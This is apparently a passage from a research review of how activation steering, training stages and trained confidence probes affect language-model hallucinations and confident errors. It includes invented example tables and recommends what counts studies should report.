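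Detecting an error is often easier than correcting it. Probes on three versions of Mistral separated confident errors from confident right answers with an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.82, so the activations contain information about errors that the output probabilities mostly lack. But in *Detection Without Correction* (2026), steering the activations at six strengths and in two layers corrected none of the errors in any of seven models. USteer corrected some errors, but most of its gains came from answers that were uncertain before steering.

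*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* similarly reports that methods applied during inference detected many errors but corrected few. For questions that a model gets wrong however they are worded, only methods that brought in outside knowledge clearly helped. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) also recommends checking answers against external evidence when errors come from wrong knowledge, since these errors can be both confident and consistent. A lookup can correct such errors, but only if something other than low confidence triggers it.

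### When the system selects for confidence

A confidence score can be high for many reasons besides correctness, such as a familiar phrase or a misconception that is common in the training data. Selecting for high scores also selects for these. *Look Before You Commit* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied models that answer questions about images and fill in the words they are most confident about first. For 87.5% of the high-confidence choices, hiding the image did not lower the model's confidence. Many of these choices may be words such as "the", which don't depend on the image, but an invented object that fits the sentence can get the same high score.

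The clearest evidence about optimisation comes from training rather than steering. *The Alignment Paradox* followed one Llama model through the public Tülu 3 training stages. The model made 63 confident errors as a base model, 258 after learning from example answers, 621 after learning from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and 852 after reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. Confident correct answers also rose, from 6.5% to 24.6% of questions, but the share of confident answers that were wrong grew from about 4% to 13%.

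The paper's explanation centres on direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that learns from pairs of answers. For each pair, DPO minimises

loss = −ln σ(β × Δ)

Here Δ measures how much more the model favours the preferred answer over the rejected one than it did before this training, β is a constant, and σ again maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The slope of the loss with respect to Δ is −β × σ(−β × Δ), which is negative for every finite Δ. Training therefore always pushes Δ up, even when the model hasn't learned the fact in question.

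Capping the gap helped when training ran for a long time. After eight passes through the data, Mistral-7B made 2,409 confident errors with ordinary DPO and 1,559 with the cap, or 35% fewer. After one pass, it made 2.4% fewer with the cap. The model had made 1,615 confident errors before this training, so the cap mostly prevented new ones.

None of these stages rewarded confidence directly, so they are only indirect evidence about what steering does. Kumaran and colleagues showed in a steering experiment that changing a model's confidence can change its behaviour. They used the difference between Gemma 3 27B's activations on high-confidence and low-confidence questions as a direction for steering. The model abstained on 66.5% of questions at the strongest push towards low confidence and on 7.0% at the strongest push towards high confidence. Pushing towards high confidence moved probability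 from the option to abstain to the possible answers, but gave the model no information about which answer was right.

### What a trained confidence score learns

One possible remedy is to train the score to predict correctness. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) examined what models learn from such training. They fine-tuned ten small open models, each with a linear probe, to predict their accuracy on multiple-choice questions in general science, medicine and arithmetic before answering them.

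They define accuracy on a question as the probability that the original model assigns to the right option. Consistency measures how concentrated the model's probabilities are, whichever option they favour. Consistency uses the same formula as Gabriel and Wang's first-token score, but over the answer options instead of the top 100 tokens.

Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.97 to a wrong option and 0.01 to each of the other three. Its accuracy is 0.01, but its consistency is 0.88. A detector would flag this question if its score tracked accuracy, but accept it if its score tracked consistency.

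Before training, the models' stated confidence had almost no correlation with accuracy (0.04). After training, the probe's correlation was 0.73 on topics absent from the training data. But the probe often tracked consistency. When Qwen3.5-9B was trained on some medical specialties and tested on others, its confidence correlated at 0.81 with accuracy and 0.94 with consistency. The model greatly overestimated its accuracy on many questions it reliably got wrong, and it never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the accuracy expected from guessing.

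In arithmetic, by contrast, confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). The test problems were very similar to the training problems. When Yax and colleagues tested the arithmetic-trained models on science and medicine, the models' confidence tracked consistency again. Across all the datasets, confidence shifted from tracking accuracy towards tracking consistency as questions became less similar to the training data. The models seem to learn how accurate they are on familiar kinds of question, and to rely on how consistent their answers are for other kinds.

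*Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that learned confidence transferred unreliably between factual recall, logic and maths. This fits Kumaran's finding that a model's reported confidence is a better predictor of whether it will commit to an answer than of whether the answer is right.

A system that steers by such a score on unfamiliar questions would favour answers the model is settled on, including wrong ones. The models in the study were small and compressed to 4 bits per weight, and they answered without written reasoning, so the result may not hold for large reasoning models. Testing on some labelled examples from the intended subject would show whether the result holds there.

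### Where the errors go

Errors that steering doesn't correct can shift in several ways, and researchers have measured some of these much better than others.

The best-documented shift is from errors to refusals. When *The Alignment Paradox* prompted Qwen3-8B to admit doubt, the prompt removed 74.8% of confident errors, but 73.7 points of that came from refusals and hedges. At most about 1% of the errors became right answers. *IDEEA* (2026) reports that inference-time intervention, which pushes activations in a fixed direction associated with truth, made Llama 2 7B more truthful but raised refusals to 31% of all answers. Choosing the direction for each input cut refusals to 8% without making the model less truthful.

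A refusal is usually better than a false answer, but steering can also remove true content. In a test on short answers, the rule that halted an answer when a probe flagged an invented name lost more than half of the correct answers. Good measurements are lacking for long answers, where steering might drop three true sentences to avoid one false one. Token-Guard's word-overlap scores, for example, don't show how many true claims were lost.

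Steering can also make right answers wrong. DoLa turned 117 of 600 confident right answers from Qwen3-8B into wrong ones, while removing only 34 confident errors. In Theron's experiment, inserting a low confidence value after a correct step led some models to abandon sound solutions. DeepConf's filter lowered one model's accuracy on a maths competition by 4 points.

*Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection* (2025) tries to prevent this by intervening only on suspect answers. The model first answers normally, and a probe checks the answer. If the probe flags it, the system generates an alternative with DoLa or random sampling, and abstains if the probe flags that too. The system keeps every answer that passes the probe, including errors the probe misses.

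Whether steering makes errors more confident is the least studied of these questions, though it may matter most to anyone who relies on a confidence threshold. Training can make errors more confident, as the rise in confident errors after instruction tuning shows. For USteer, Liu and colleagues report the effect on average confidence only for right and wrong answers combined. Counting the wrong answers that steering pushed above a fixed confidence threshold would answer the question.

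Errors can also become harder for outside checkers to find. *The Hallucination Snowball* inserted 346 false statements into a pipeline of four AI agents and ran two detectors after each stage. Between the first stage and the last, a GPT-4o judge's detection rate fell from 72.0% to 50.9%, and a retrieval-based checker's fell from 91.9% to 67.1%. By the end, both detectors missed the same 82 statements. The statements became harder to detect because other agents rewrote them, so the figures don't apply directly to steering. But a system that repeatedly has a model rewrite doubtful sentences could have a similar effect, and its designers should test for it.

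### Fewer errors, more confident errors

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 300 wrong. Steering reduces the errors to 260, so accuracy rises from 70% to 74%, but the number of errors above the confidence threshold rises from 120 to 210. The table shows the full results for this invented example.

| | Before steering | After steering |
|---|---|---|
| Right, high confidence | 480 | 640 |
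| Wrong, high confidence | 120 | 210 |
| Right, low confidence | 220 | 100 |
| Wrong, low confidence | 180 | 50 |

Steering leaves a user who accepts every answer with 40 fewer errors. But a company whose staff check and correct every low-confidence answer is worse off, because 75% more errors get through. Its staff corrected 180 errors and let 120 through before steering, and they correct 50 and let 210 through afterwards.

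The staff now check 150 answers instead of 400, so they could also check the 250 least confident of the remaining answers. To get back to 120 undetected errors, they would need to find 90 errors among those 250, an error rate of 36%. The rate among all high-confidence answers is 25%. At that rate they would find about 62 errors and miss 148, still more than the original 120.

The outcome depends on whether the score still ranks errors below correct answers. If steering raised every score without changing their order, the company can raise its threshold to compensate. But no threshold will separate confident errors from confident correct answers if steering has mixed their scores together.

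### The counts a study should report

To tell these cases apart, a study needs to follow each question and report how many answers moved from each outcome to every other outcome. Accuracy before and after steering isn't enough. The next table shows these counts for the example, again with invented figures.

| Before steering | Right after | Wrong after, high confidence | Wrong after, low confidence |
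|---|---|---|---|
| Right (700) | 670 | 25 | 5 |
| Wrong, high confidence (120) | 10 | 110 | 0 |
| Wrong, low confidence (180) | 60 | 75 | 45 |

In this example, steering corrected 70 wrong answers and made 30 correct ones wrong, for a net gain of 40 correct answers. It also turned 75 low-confidence errors into high-confidence ones, which doesn't change accuracy. A real study should add a row and a column for refusals, so that readers don't mistake an error that became "I don't know" for a correction.

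Huang recommends reporting which right answers turned wrong, because a higher average can hide the loss of one kind of knowledge. If most of the 30 answers that turned wrong concerned drug doses, for example, a hospital would want to know.

The study should set the confidence threshold before steering and use the same one afterwards. It should also report the score's AUROC before and after steering, calculated within each question if the system chooses among traces. If steering acts directly on the score, as in USteer, the study should also check the remaining errors with a detector that wasn't used for steering.

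A study should compare steering with a plain rerun, because some errors disappear without any steering, as the Mistral control shows. It should also include an unsteered method that uses the same amount of computation, such as a majority vote. For long answers, the study should count supported and unsupported claims before and after steering, since a text with half as many errors may also have lost half of its true claims.
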